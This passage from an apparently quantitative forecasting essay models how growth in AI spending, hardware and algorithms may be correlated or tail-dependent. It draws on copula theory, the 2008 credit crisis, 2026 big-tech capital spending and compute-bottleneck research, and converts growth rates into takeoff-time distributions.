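| 2.09 OOM a year (123×) | 0.002% | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.47% |

At the first threshold, correlation triples the probability, and the mixture, which adds tail dependence, gives a very slightly lower probability than the Gaussian. At the last threshold, correlation raises the probability from about 1 in 43,000 to 1 in 1,000, and tail dependence raises it again to about 1 in 420. The distributions are symmetric, so the same probabilities apply to unusually slow growth. Growth of at most 0.01 OOMs a year, which is close to a standstill, is as likely as growth of at least 2.09 OOMs a year.

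The choice of copula therefore matters little for a forecaster's 90% interval, but it does matter to someone planning for a one-in-a-thousand outcome. Even there, the factor of 2.4 is small compared with other uncertainties. Raising the standard deviation for algorithms from 0.20 to 0.24 would give growth above 2.09 OOMs a probability of 0.26% under the Gaussian copula, slightly more than the mixture gives with the original spread. Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree by far more than that increase.

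The choice of copula affects the chance that all three factors are extreme together more than it affects the chance of very high total growth. All three land in their top tenth 1.6% of the time under the Gaussian copula and 5% of the time under the mixture. For the top hundredth, the chances are about 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 200, a nearly fourteenfold difference. The difference is smaller for total growth because hardware growth varies so little that fast growth in spending and algorithms can produce a very high total even when hardware growth isn't extreme.

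Even a small chance that three factors move in lockstep makes it much more likely that all three are extreme at once. Suppose the factors have a 5% chance of being comonotone and are otherwise independent. Their correlation is 0.05, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most data sets. Yet all three land in their top hundredth about once in 2,000 draws, more often than under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5.

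Pairwise tail dependence also doesn't determine how likely three factors are to be extreme together. An example in Embrechts and colleagues' paper can be adapted into two models of three factors, both with a coefficient of 0.5 for every pair. In the first, whenever one factor is extreme, there is a 50% chance that both the others are too. In the second, whenever one factor is extreme, exactly one of the others is too, so all three are never extreme together. A forecaster who specifies only the three pairwise coefficients therefore leaves open whether all three factors can boom at once.

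### When a common factor creates tail dependence

A shared cause produces correlation almost automatically. Whether it produces tail dependence depends on the shape of the shared shock. Take a model in which each factor's growth, in OOMs a year, is the sum of two shocks:

growth in a factor = common shock + separate shock

Krupskii, Huser and Genton (2015), in *Factor Copula Models for Replicated Spatial Data*, worked out the coefficient for a model of this form, which they developed for measurements such as temperatures at nearby places. Their separate shocks are normal. The result depends on how fast the probability of a large common shock falls:

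- If it falls faster than exponentially, the coefficient is 0. A normal common shock belongs here, but so do some shocks with tails heavier than normal.
- If it falls exponentially, the coefficient is between 0 and 1.
- If it falls more slowly than that, the coefficient is 1.

The exponential case is the boundary because, when an exponential shock passes a threshold, the amount by which it overshoots has the same distribution however high the threshold is. The separate shocks therefore keep the same influence over which factors pass a high threshold. With a heavier tail, the typical overshoot grows as the threshold rises, until the separate shocks no longer matter. With a lighter tail, the overshoot shrinks, and a factor becomes extreme partly because of its own separate shock.

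For an exponential common shock with mean m, and separate shocks that are independent of each other with standard deviation s, Krupskii and colleagues' formula becomes

λ_U = 2Φ(−s / (m√2))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If m = s, the growth factors have a correlation of 0.5 and an upper tail dependence of 0.48. A normal common shock with the same variance would give the same correlation of 0.5 and no tail dependence. The exponential shock leaves the lower tail at zero, since it can't be strongly negative. By subtracting a second exponential shock, a modeller can give slumps a coefficient of their own.

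It is therefore not enough for the common shock to have a heavier tail than the separate ones. When the separate shocks are normal in OOMs, the common shock must be at least exponential in OOMs, and so must follow something like a power law when expressed as a multiplier. Engelke and colleagues reach the same boundary from the multiplicative side. In their version a common multiplier R scales separate multipliers W₁ and W₂, and the probability that R exceeds x falls as x^(−α). If the separate multipliers have sufficiently light tails,

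λ_U = E[min(W₁^α / E[W₁^α], W₂^α / E[W₂^α])]

where E denotes an average. The coefficient is positive because separate multipliers that are always above zero can weaken the effect of a huge common one but can't cancel it. With lognormal separate multipliers this reproduces the exponential formula above.

The condition changes if the separate shocks also have heavy tails. Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, studied share prices, with the return on the whole market as the common shock. If market and company shocks both follow Student t distributions with ν degrees of freedom, the tail dependence between a share and the market is

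λ = 1 / (1 + (σ/β)^ν)

where β is the share's sensitivity to the market and σ is the scale of the company's own shocks relative to the market's. With β = σ the coefficient is 0.5, even though the common shock's tail is no heavier than the company's. (The paper also assigns exponential common shocks a coefficient of zero. That conflicts with Krupskii and colleagues' result, and a direct calculation supports Krupskii and colleagues.)

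Malevergne and Sornette estimated these coefficients for shares on the New York Stock Exchange and compared them with how often individual shares had extreme losses on the market's ten worst days between 1962 and 2000. The estimates matched those frequencies well, apart from a bias that they attribute to the crash of October 1987, when shares moved almost in lockstep. The crash looks more like a separate regime than a large draw from the usual distribution.

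Regimes can also produce tail dependence without power laws. In the mixture above, the coefficient equals the probability of the lockstep regime because that regime is no more volatile than the other. If it is more volatile, it accounts for a growing share of outcomes further into the tail. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that all the factors are comonotone with twice their usual standard deviation, and that otherwise they are independent. When one factor is at least two of its usual standard deviations above its median, another is too 45% of the time. This rises to 85% at three standard deviations and 99% at four.

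Evidence that growth factors share a cause supports correlation between them, but tail dependence requires a further argument. Either large shared shocks must be much more common than a normal distribution implies, or there must be a state of the world in which all the factors speed up or slow down together.

### Products and sums with heavy tails

Dependence matters less when a single factor has a much heavier tail than the rest. A standard result known as Breiman's lemma covers the product of two independent positive quantities, X and Y, where X has a power-law tail with exponent α and Y has a lighter one. For large x,

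P(XY > x) ≈ E[Y^α] × P(X > x)

The lighter-tailed factor multiplies the tail probability by a constant but doesn't change how fast that probability falls. In *Dependence Control at Large*, a study of wireless channels, Sun (2018) notes that a dominant factor's tail can also bound the tail of a product of dependent factors.

Suppose algorithmic growth in the running example had an exponential upper tail, so that the probability of exceeding a given rate fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each additional 0.2 OOM a year. Hardware and spending keep their normal distributions and are independent of algorithms. Letting hardware and spending vary independently of each other, instead of fixing both at their medians, would multiply the chance of any very high total by about 1.37. If they had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be about 1.50. Neither factor depends on how high the threshold is,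 whereas in the all-normal example the effect of correlation grew without limit as the threshold rose. Analysts who decided that only algorithms had such a tail should therefore put more effort into measuring it than into estimating the correlation between hardware and spending.

Asmussen and Rojas-Nandayapa showed in 2008 that the component with the largest variance governs the upper tail of a sum of correlated lognormal quantities. This is partly because such quantities have a Gaussian copula and therefore zero tail dependence, so the chance that two components are enormous at once is negligible compared with the chance that one is.

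Gulisashvili and Tankov find that the probability of an extremely small sum of two components with equal variance depends, to a first approximation, on the variance multiplied by (1 + ρ)/2. This factor, (1 + ρ)/2, also governs joint extremes of the Gaussian copula. In simulations, their approximation improved slowly as the threshold became more extreme, and it gave the right order of magnitude over a wide range. Forecasters should not expect much more accuracy than that from any of these limiting results.

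### The Gaussian copula in finance

Financial data are far more plentiful than data on AI progress, but even they are often not enough to identify the copula. In their earlier paper, Malevergne and Sornette tested the Gaussian copula on pairs of currencies, metals and large American shares. They rejected it for most pairs of metals but not for most pairs of shares. Over ten years of daily exchange rates, between 40% and 60% of the currency pairs were compatible with the Gaussian copula, depending on how the test measured the mismatch.

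Failing to reject the Gaussian copula was weak evidence for it. Malevergne and Sornette ran the same test on artificial series of 1,250 observations drawn from t distributions. It easily detected the difference from a Gaussian copula at 4 degrees of freedom, but couldn't do so reliably at 20. Mistaking a t copula with 20 degrees of freedom for a Gaussian one would be harmless for weakly correlated assets, since its tail dependence is below 0.7% when the correlation is under about 0.3. But its tail dependence exceeds 10% when the correlation is above roughly 0.7 to 0.8. In the worst case that the test could miss, the neglected tail dependence coefficient was about 0.6.

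The best-known failure of the Gaussian copula occurred in credit markets. In 2000 David Li proposed using it to model defaults by many borrowers. Banks and rating agencies widely used his approach for collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans or bonds. Investors in the senior portion of a pool lose money only after many loans have defaulted, so the value of that portion depends heavily on the chance that defaults occur together. When house prices fell across the United States, mortgage defaults rose together, and many top-rated securities lost much of their value.

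The episode shows how much damage a shared shock can do when modelers estimate dependence from calmer conditions. It doesn't establish that the copula's missing tail dependence was the main error, because the same model gives very different results with different inputs. For a very large pool of loans that each have a 5% chance of default, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.1 gives a 0.4% chance that more than a fifth of them default. Raising the correlation to 0.3 increases that chance to 4.3%. Doubling each loan's chance of default instead, with the correlation still at 0.1, increases it to 6.3%. Analysts who underestimated how far house prices could fall would have got both inputs wrong, and replacing the copula would not have corrected either.

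## Why compute, hardware and algorithms may move together

In credit markets, the shared shock was a fall in house prices. The nearest equivalent in AI is a change in how much money investors will supply.

### Capital

Investment buys chips for training runs, gives chipmakers the revenue to design better ones, and pays for the researchers and experiments behind new algorithms. Epoch AI built these links into *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy. In the model, a single planner divides investment among computing equipment, hardware research and software research, and the extra output from AI helps finance further investment. The model also includes the costs of expanding capacity quickly, so a surge in investment doesn't immediately produce a matching increase in compute.

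According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined forecast for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres, but these serve customers as well as train models, so the figures are only a rough guide to the spending factor in the running example.

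Until recently the four companies could easily pay for this from their own operations. Their operating cash flow exceeded their investment by $144 billion in the first nine months of 2025, but by only $1.3 billion a year later, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish finance site. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them about $163 billion short of cash.

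Spending therefore depends more on investors' mood than it did a year ago. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their third-quarter results. If investors stay wary, the companies may have to slow chip purchases and research at the same time.

Higher spending can also lower hardware price-performance. If chipmakers can't expand output quickly, extra money bids up chip prices and compute per dollar falls. Nvidia's dominance of the AI chip market, noted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), makes this more likely. Suppose a 1% rise in price leads chipmakers to supply 1% more compute. A tenfold rise in spending would then raise prices 3.2-fold and buy only 3.2 times as much compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, half of the growth in spending would go to higher prices.

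The running example cannot produce an offset that large. Its standard deviations are 0.05 OOM a year for hardware and 0.15 for spending, so even a perfect negative correlation would cancel only a third of a spending shock. A forecaster who expects strong price effects needs a larger standard deviation for hardware as well as a negative correlation. The historical record is unclear, since spending kept rising through both the slow and the fast growth in price-performance after 2023. The sign of the correlation may also depend on the forecast period, because higher prices have an immediate effect, while chip research improves price-performance only once new designs reach the market.

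Labs also have to divide their budgets between chips and salaries. If a lab with a fixed budget raises the share it spends on compute from 50% to 60%, its compute spending rises by a fifth and its staff spending falls by a fifth. If the budget doubles at the same time, compute spending rises by 140% and staff spending by 60%. The trade-off therefore produces a negative correlation between compute and staff spending only when budgets are nearly flat.

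Microsoft may be making such a trade-off. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees to trim its budget. It spent $45.2 billion on capital investment that quarter. Most of those employees presumably were not involved in AI research, though.

At OpenAI, growth seems to have outweighed any trade-off between staff and compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the company's staff has grown about 2.3× a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a lower figure of 1.6×, but find that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training has grown roughly exponentially since 2018. Staff and compute have both grown quickly, as one would expect if the same investment pays for them.

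### Researchers who work on both hardware and software

Hardware and algorithmic progress could be correlated if the same researchers improve both chips and algorithms. There is little direct evidence of how often engineers move between the two fields, but some of the work overlaps. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that developers used to train two families of open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Several make better use of hardware without changing the mathematics. ZeRO, for example, divides a model's training among many chips. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) suggests that newer image-recognition models may owe part of their efficiency to operations that chips can run in parallel.

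Chip design and algorithm research draw on some of the same engineers, but their progress won't necessarily be positively correlated. If the number of capable engineers is fixed, each one who leaves to design chips means one fewer working on algorithms. But both fields can speed up together if high salaries draw more people into them. Much of chip progress also comes from manufacturing, which requires different skills.

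### Compute for experiments

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so slower growth in compute could slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues modelled this link to study how slower compute growth would affect AI's time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR defines an AI system's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

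The model has two equations. If C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, then

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The first equation makes the time horizon some function of effective compute. In the second, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

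g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

where g is growth in OOMs per year. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress would approach this rate within months, because compute is growing so quickly.

They then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of compute, so effective compute grows in proportion to compute. METR's time horizon and OpenAI's compute have both grown at roughly constant rates, which in this model implies that the time horizon is a power of effective compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute stayed on its earlier trend.

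This would make the growth factors strongly dependent on one another. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. In the running example, hardware and spending together raise compute by 0.574 OOM a year, so algorithms would improve by 0.545 OOM (3.5×) a year. If hardware and spending were independent and all three standard deviations stayed the same, algorithms would correlate at 0.71 with spending and 0.24 with hardware. The resulting covariances would add 0.0475 to the variance of total growth. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair happens to add the same amount.

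Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the time horizon is a power of effective compute, plotting its logarithm against the logarithm of compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and training data. Most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models.

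The test supports the first equation but does not address the second, because training a larger Llama model shows what more compute does when algorithms stay the same. The dependence between growth factors comes from how extra experiments affect algorithms. The long-run trends don't establish that effect either, since both could have looked just as smooth if algorithms had improved steadily for reasons unrelated to compute.

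The model also leaves out research staff because it assumes that compute is the main constraint on progress. Whitfill and colleagues add staff as a second input in an appendix, using an estimate that staff account for 67% of research effort at OpenAI. Halving growth in compute then reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so they conclude that the predictions hardly change.

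Dependence between the factors changes much more. Most of the 45% comes from the direct effect of having less training compute, which would occur even if algorithms were independent of compute. With staff in the model, an extra OOM of compute growth raises algorithmic growth by 0.31 OOM instead of 0.95, and the correlation between algorithms and spending in the running example falls from 0.71 to 0.24. The stronger link would return if staff numbers rose and fell with compute, which Whitfill and colleagues consider plausible because the same investment drives both.

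Barnett's catalogue gives another reason to doubt that compute is the main constraint. He estimated how much compute the original research used for each of the 36 innovations. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

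However, his figures probably understate the need for compute. They cover published experiments and leave out failed attempts, the largest labs' private research, and much of the later work to check that an innovation still helps in larger models. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). That is faster than chips were getting cheaper, so researchers were spending more on each innovation.

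### Can researchers replace compute?

If compute became scarce, labs might compensate with more careful experiments and better ideas. How much they could compensate depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which labs raise compute per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and researchers are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case plenty of one is of limited use without the other.

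Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they measured compute as the total used for research, and −0.10 when they measured it as the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are perfect complements.

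The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In a later check on their own forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training used a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, which would make research compute about nine times training compute. Either ratio would give the same elasticities if it were constant, but a ratio that changed over time could bias them.

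The fixed ratio also means that the number of large experiments never varies in the data, so the second estimate depends entirely on how the number of staff varied with prices and training compute. The first estimate is less secure than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold between substitutes and complements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise describes the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck as mixed.

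Whether research compute and researchers are complements or substitutes affects tail dependence. In the long run, if they are complements, the slower-growing input determines how fast algorithms improve, and if they are substitutes, the faster-growing one does. The next table gives the chance that algorithmic growth is extreme when compute growth is extreme, assuming that growth in research compute and growth in the number of researchers are independent and have the same distribution.

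| Relationship | Both in slowest 1%, given that compute is | Both in fastest 1%, given that compute is |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 50% | 10% |
| Substitutes | 10% | 50% |

For complements, the lower tail dependence coefficient is 0.5 and the upper one is 0. A severe shortage of compute is enough to slow algorithmic progress, but a glut doesn't help much unless staff numbers also grow exceptionally fast. For substitutes, the coefficients are reversed. A simple common factor would produce tail dependence only if large shocks were unusually common, but neither of these results requires that. The 0.5 assumes that compute and staff growth are equally variable. If both are normally distributed, the lower coefficient for complements is 1 when compute growth varies more than staff growth, and 0 when it varies less.

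These figures apply to total research compute. If researchers instead need experiments at the scale of the largest models, they could run just as many after a slump that cut research and training compute by the same proportion. Algorithmic progress would then slow only if labs protected their largest training runs by cutting experiments, or if staff numbers fell too.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

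Extra compute can also increase the benefit of algorithms that researchers have already found. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The current version of the paper accounts for 3,360× of that gain, about half the total in the breakdown that Tadepalli uses. Measured in logarithms, 88% of the 3,360× comes from the two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and the rebalancing of model size and training data. Even if none of the unexplained gain depended on scale, those two changes would make up 72% of the full 22,000× on the same logarithmic measure.

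Without growth in compute, algorithms might have improved only 17-fold over the 11 years, or about 29% a year. This figure is the product of the 2.6× gain that doesn't depend on scale and the unexplained 6.5×, on the generous assumption that none of the unexplained gain depends on scale. The original estimate of 22,000× is equivalent to about 150% a year.

These results rely on a long extrapolation. They are also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with compute, which few researchers have studied, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* doesn't provide an independent check, because its direct estimates include too few starting models across different scales of compute.

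Barnett's results are compatible with strong scale dependence. By his estimate, the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the 2023 compute level in the extrapolation. The transformer took little compute to find, but its full benefit required far larger training runs. Limits on compute could still delay similar discoveries if the new algorithms look unimpressive in small experiments.

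The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as compute grows. They have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so their rate of improvement against that baseline is zero. A past correlation between compute and algorithmic efficiency may therefore partly reflect the choice of an old baseline, and it doesn't guarantee that more compute will widen the advantage of future algorithms over today's.

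Breakthroughs could also weaken the dependence. In the reconstruction, the switch to transformers alone accounted for nearly three-quarters of the progress, measured on a log scale. If future progress also depends on rare discoveries, their timing may have little to do with investment in a given year, and algorithms could improve very quickly or hardly at all while spending stayed on trend. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute most of the past improvement to many small changes. Steady, small improvements would probably follow budgets more closely.

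### How measurement errors create correlations

Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress as whatever remains after they account for compute. Whitfill and colleagues do this with their model. If e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises with 1% more training compute, then

g(A) = g(time horizon) / e − g(C)

One set of estimates puts e at about 0.45 and algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. Compute growth and algorithmic growth are two parts of a single measured total, so an error in compute growth produces an equal and opposite error in algorithmic growth. An error in e is not offset this way because it changes the total.

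The choice of test also affects how much of the improvement each factor seems to explain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* points out that old models soon reach an easy target with larger training runs, so algorithms seem to contribute little. If the target is difficult, algorithms seem to explain nearly all the improvement. Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress can differ about tenfold for this reason.

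Labs choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their algorithms perform in smaller tests, which can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) analyses this choice using the amount of training data, one of the main determinants of training compute. If labs with better algorithms also use more data, a standard analysis attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and so understates algorithmic progress. The analysis overstates progress if those labs use less data.

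The bias can be large. In simulations with true algorithmic progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between the amount of data and the quality of algorithms lowered the estimate to 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. Whitfill warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed algorithms differ between labs.

Whitfill sees plausible arguments for either a positive or a negative correlation between the amount of data a lab trains on and the quality of its algorithms. Labs with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a lab whose algorithms already put it ahead may see no need to train on more data. His one piece of evidence suggests a negative correlation. The exponent relating data to performance is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the historical data. Taken at face value, this would mean that the historical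 estimate overstates algorithmic progress ninefold, though Whitfill stresses that the gap could have many other causes. The correlation is also between labs, whereas a forecaster needs to know how the factors move together over time. Labs with better algorithms might spend less than their rivals even while investment raises both factors across the industry.

### Shared slowdowns and shared booms

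Most of these links are roughly proportional, so faster growth in compute brings somewhat faster growth in algorithms. A proportional link produces correlation, but it meets the common-factor condition for tail dependence only if large shocks to compute are unusually common. Tail dependence is more likely when a link strengthens in bad times or good ones.

| Channel | Usual effect | Possible effect in the extremes |
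|---|---|---|
| Investment | Positive correlation | Slow-tail dependence if outside funding dries up |
| Chip prices | Negative correlation between spending and hardware | Limits shared booms |
| Compute for experiments | Positive correlation | Slow-tail dependence if compute and researchers are complements; fast-tail dependence if they are substitutes |
| Algorithms that depend on scale | Positive correlation | None without extreme shocks to compute |
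| Measurement errors | Often negative correlation | No clear reason to expect any |
| Long pause in training | Little effect in normal years | Slow-tail dependence between compute and algorithms |

Investment could have a threshold of this kind. A fall in share prices can force companies to buy fewer chips if they rely on new shares and debt, but it needn't if they can pay from their own cash. The largest cloud companies went from a wide margin of cash to almost none within a year, so data from earlier years may understate how strongly the factors would move together in a slump. Chipmakers could suffer in the same slump. Finance.ua reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are supporting Meta's plan to raise $95 billion, which ties their finances more closely to those of a company that buys chips.

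A funding crisis isn't inevitable. Business Standard notes that all four cloud companies remain very profitable and that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year. A crisis could make chips cheaper, improving price-performance for anyone still able to buy them. It would probably slow spending and algorithmic progress together before it slowed hardware progress.

Shortages of chips or electricity have less predictable effects. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. This 3% cut is too small to reveal much about severe shortages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that if most gains depend on scale, limits on energy, chip supply or computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress too. Barnett expects researchers to adapt by running smaller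 experiments, abandoning unpromising ones sooner and looking for methods that need less compute. They can probably offset a mild shortage this way more easily than a severe one, so the dependence between compute and algorithms may strengthen as a shortage gets worse.

AI developers also paused some of their training in 2026, but short pauses are a weak source of dependence. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, and the lab keeps its chips and researchers, so it may be able to catch up afterwards. If only one lab pauses, its competitors can keep training.

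A long industry-wide pause could have a much greater effect, especially if it covered experiments as well as large training runs. Suppose such a pause has a 3% chance of happening and would push growth in both training compute and algorithms below anything that occurs without one. Whenever one factor was in its slowest 3% of outcomes, the other would be too. If the two were independent, this would be true in only 3% of those cases. The tail dependence coefficient would still depend on whether a deeper slowdown in one factor meant a deeper slowdown in the other, but someone planning for a one-in-fifty slowdown would not need to know the coefficient. Chip designers could keep working during a pause, so hardware might keep improving until falling sales reduced their research budgets.

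Shared booms have fewer obvious causes. A surge of investment raises chip prices, takes time to turn into new data centres, and can't immediately increase the number of experienced researchers. These limits matter most when everyone tries to expand at once. A boom in compute could still speed up algorithmic progress if compute can replace researchers. This would most likely happen through AI systems that automate research, because more compute could then run more AI researchers.

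## From growth rates to takeoff times

Shared causes can speed up or slow down several growth factors at once. Forecasters want to know how many years takeoff will last, so the argument's fourth premise is that the effect of this dependence between factors remains when growth rates are converted into years.

### Distance divided by speed

The simplest calculation is

takeoff time = distance / speed

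With Davidson's milestones and his best guess of 4 OOMs for the distance, the median takeoff in the running example lasts 3.8 years. The next table gives the range of takeoff times, in years, if the three growth rates are constant but unknown and normally distributed.

| Dependence | 1st percentile | 5th | Median | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
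| Pairwise correlation 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 14.8 |
| Comonotone | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 33 |

Raising the correlation from zero to 0.5 shortens the 1st percentile of takeoff time by three months and lengthens the 99th by six years. The speeds at those two percentiles move by the same amount, but a given change in speed affects takeoff time much more when progress is slow. Slowing from 1.6 to 1.5 OOMs a year adds two months to takeoff, while slowing from 0.5 to 0.4 adds two years.

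Correlation adds the same probability to both tails, however, because the distribution of speeds is symmetric. A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that takeoff lasts less than two years from 0.01% to 0.23%, and raises the chance that it lasts more than 40 years by about as much. On a chart of takeoff times, the slow tail would spread across decades, while the fast tail would barely move.

Much of that stretch comes from the normal distribution, which allows growth to be zero or negative. The chance that this happens, and takeoff never finishes, is about 1 in 53,000 with independent factors, 1 in 1,200 with a correlation of 0.5 and 1 in 230 with comonotone factors. Growth just above zero gives takeoffs that last centuries, and these are likely enough to make the mean takeoff time infinite even without the cases that never finish. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity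 may not be so unpredictable*, point out the same problem in a model of global warming. Dividing by a quantity that has a positive probability density at zero produces a power-law tail with no finite mean.

Growth could fall to zero, but only if developers cut spending as fast as hardware and algorithms improved. A lognormal distribution for speed rules out zero growth. With the same median and the same ratio of standard deviation to mean, the 1st to 99th percentile range of takeoff times is 2.2 to 6.6 years for independent factors and 1.8 to 7.9 years at a correlation of 0.5. Correlation still adds more years to the slow end than it takes off the fast end, but the 14.8-year figure no longer appears. Forecasters who quote the slow tail of such a model should check how it treats growth near zero.

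The range also depends on assuming constant growth rates. If growth instead fluctuated randomly from moment to moment, with the same standard deviation over a year and a correlation of 0.5, the range would shrink to about 2.6 to 5.5 years.

### When the distance is uncertain too

We can roughly represent Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs with a lognormal distance that has a median of 4 OOMs and a 90% interval of 1.8 to 9.1. We keep the lognormal speeds.

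| Distance | Independent growth factors | Pairwise correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 OOMs | 2.2 to 6.6 years | 1.8 to 7.9 years |
| Uncertain, unrelated to speed | 1.05 to 13.8 years | 0.97 to 15.0 years |
| Uncertain, correlation −0.5 with speed | 0.83 to 17.4 years | 0.73 to 19.8 years |

Correlation among the growth factors has much less effect when the distance is uncertain. On a logarithmic scale, it widens the distribution by 30% when the distance is fixed but by only 6% when the distance is uncertain.

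The bottom row reflects an argument by Davidson. If the most advanced AI is easier to develop than expected, the distance is probably shorter, since it can't exceed the total improvement still needed. Developers would also cover it faster. They can quickly increase the compute in the largest training run by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for it, and if the target is easy, that share is still small when takeoff begins. In Davidson's simplified model without AI automation, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and by 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share. In that model, 4 OOMs take 8 years, so if growth slows abruptly, it does so about 2.7 years into takeoff. A distance of 1 OOM would then take 1.4 years, and a distance of 8 OOMs would take 18.

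A correlation of −0.5 between distance and speed widens the distribution by a further 20%, more than three times as much as the correlation among growth factors does. When all the growth factors are correlated at 0.5, adding this correlation raises the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 1.2% to 3.0%. A forecaster who models the dependence among growth factors in detail but samples distance independently could miss the more important correlation.

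Distance and speed may also be positively correlated, because both are measured in effective compute, which is estimated using uncertain figures for algorithmic progress. Someone who judges the distance by analogy, say as twice the improvement between two past models, will overstate both distance and speed if they overestimate past algorithmic progress. The errors then cancel when distance is divided by speed. With a correlation of +0.5, the range would be 1.4 to 10.5 years.

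### Returns to research

Dividing by a fixed speed leaves out AI's own contribution to AI research. As AI does more of this research, progress during takeoff changes the speed of takeoff. This feedback loop doesn't necessarily accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* treats AI improving AI as one of many positive feedback loops and examines the general conditions under which they accelerate.

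Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model of software research, like Tadepalli's, uses the equation that Whitfill and colleagues applied to experiments. With A still standing for software efficiency, and R for all research effort instead of experiments alone, it becomes

dA/dt ∝ R^λ × A^(1−β)

As before, λ measures the effect of extra effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

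Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down. Each doubling takes

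2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. For example, let λ = 1 and let the first doubling take six months.

| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
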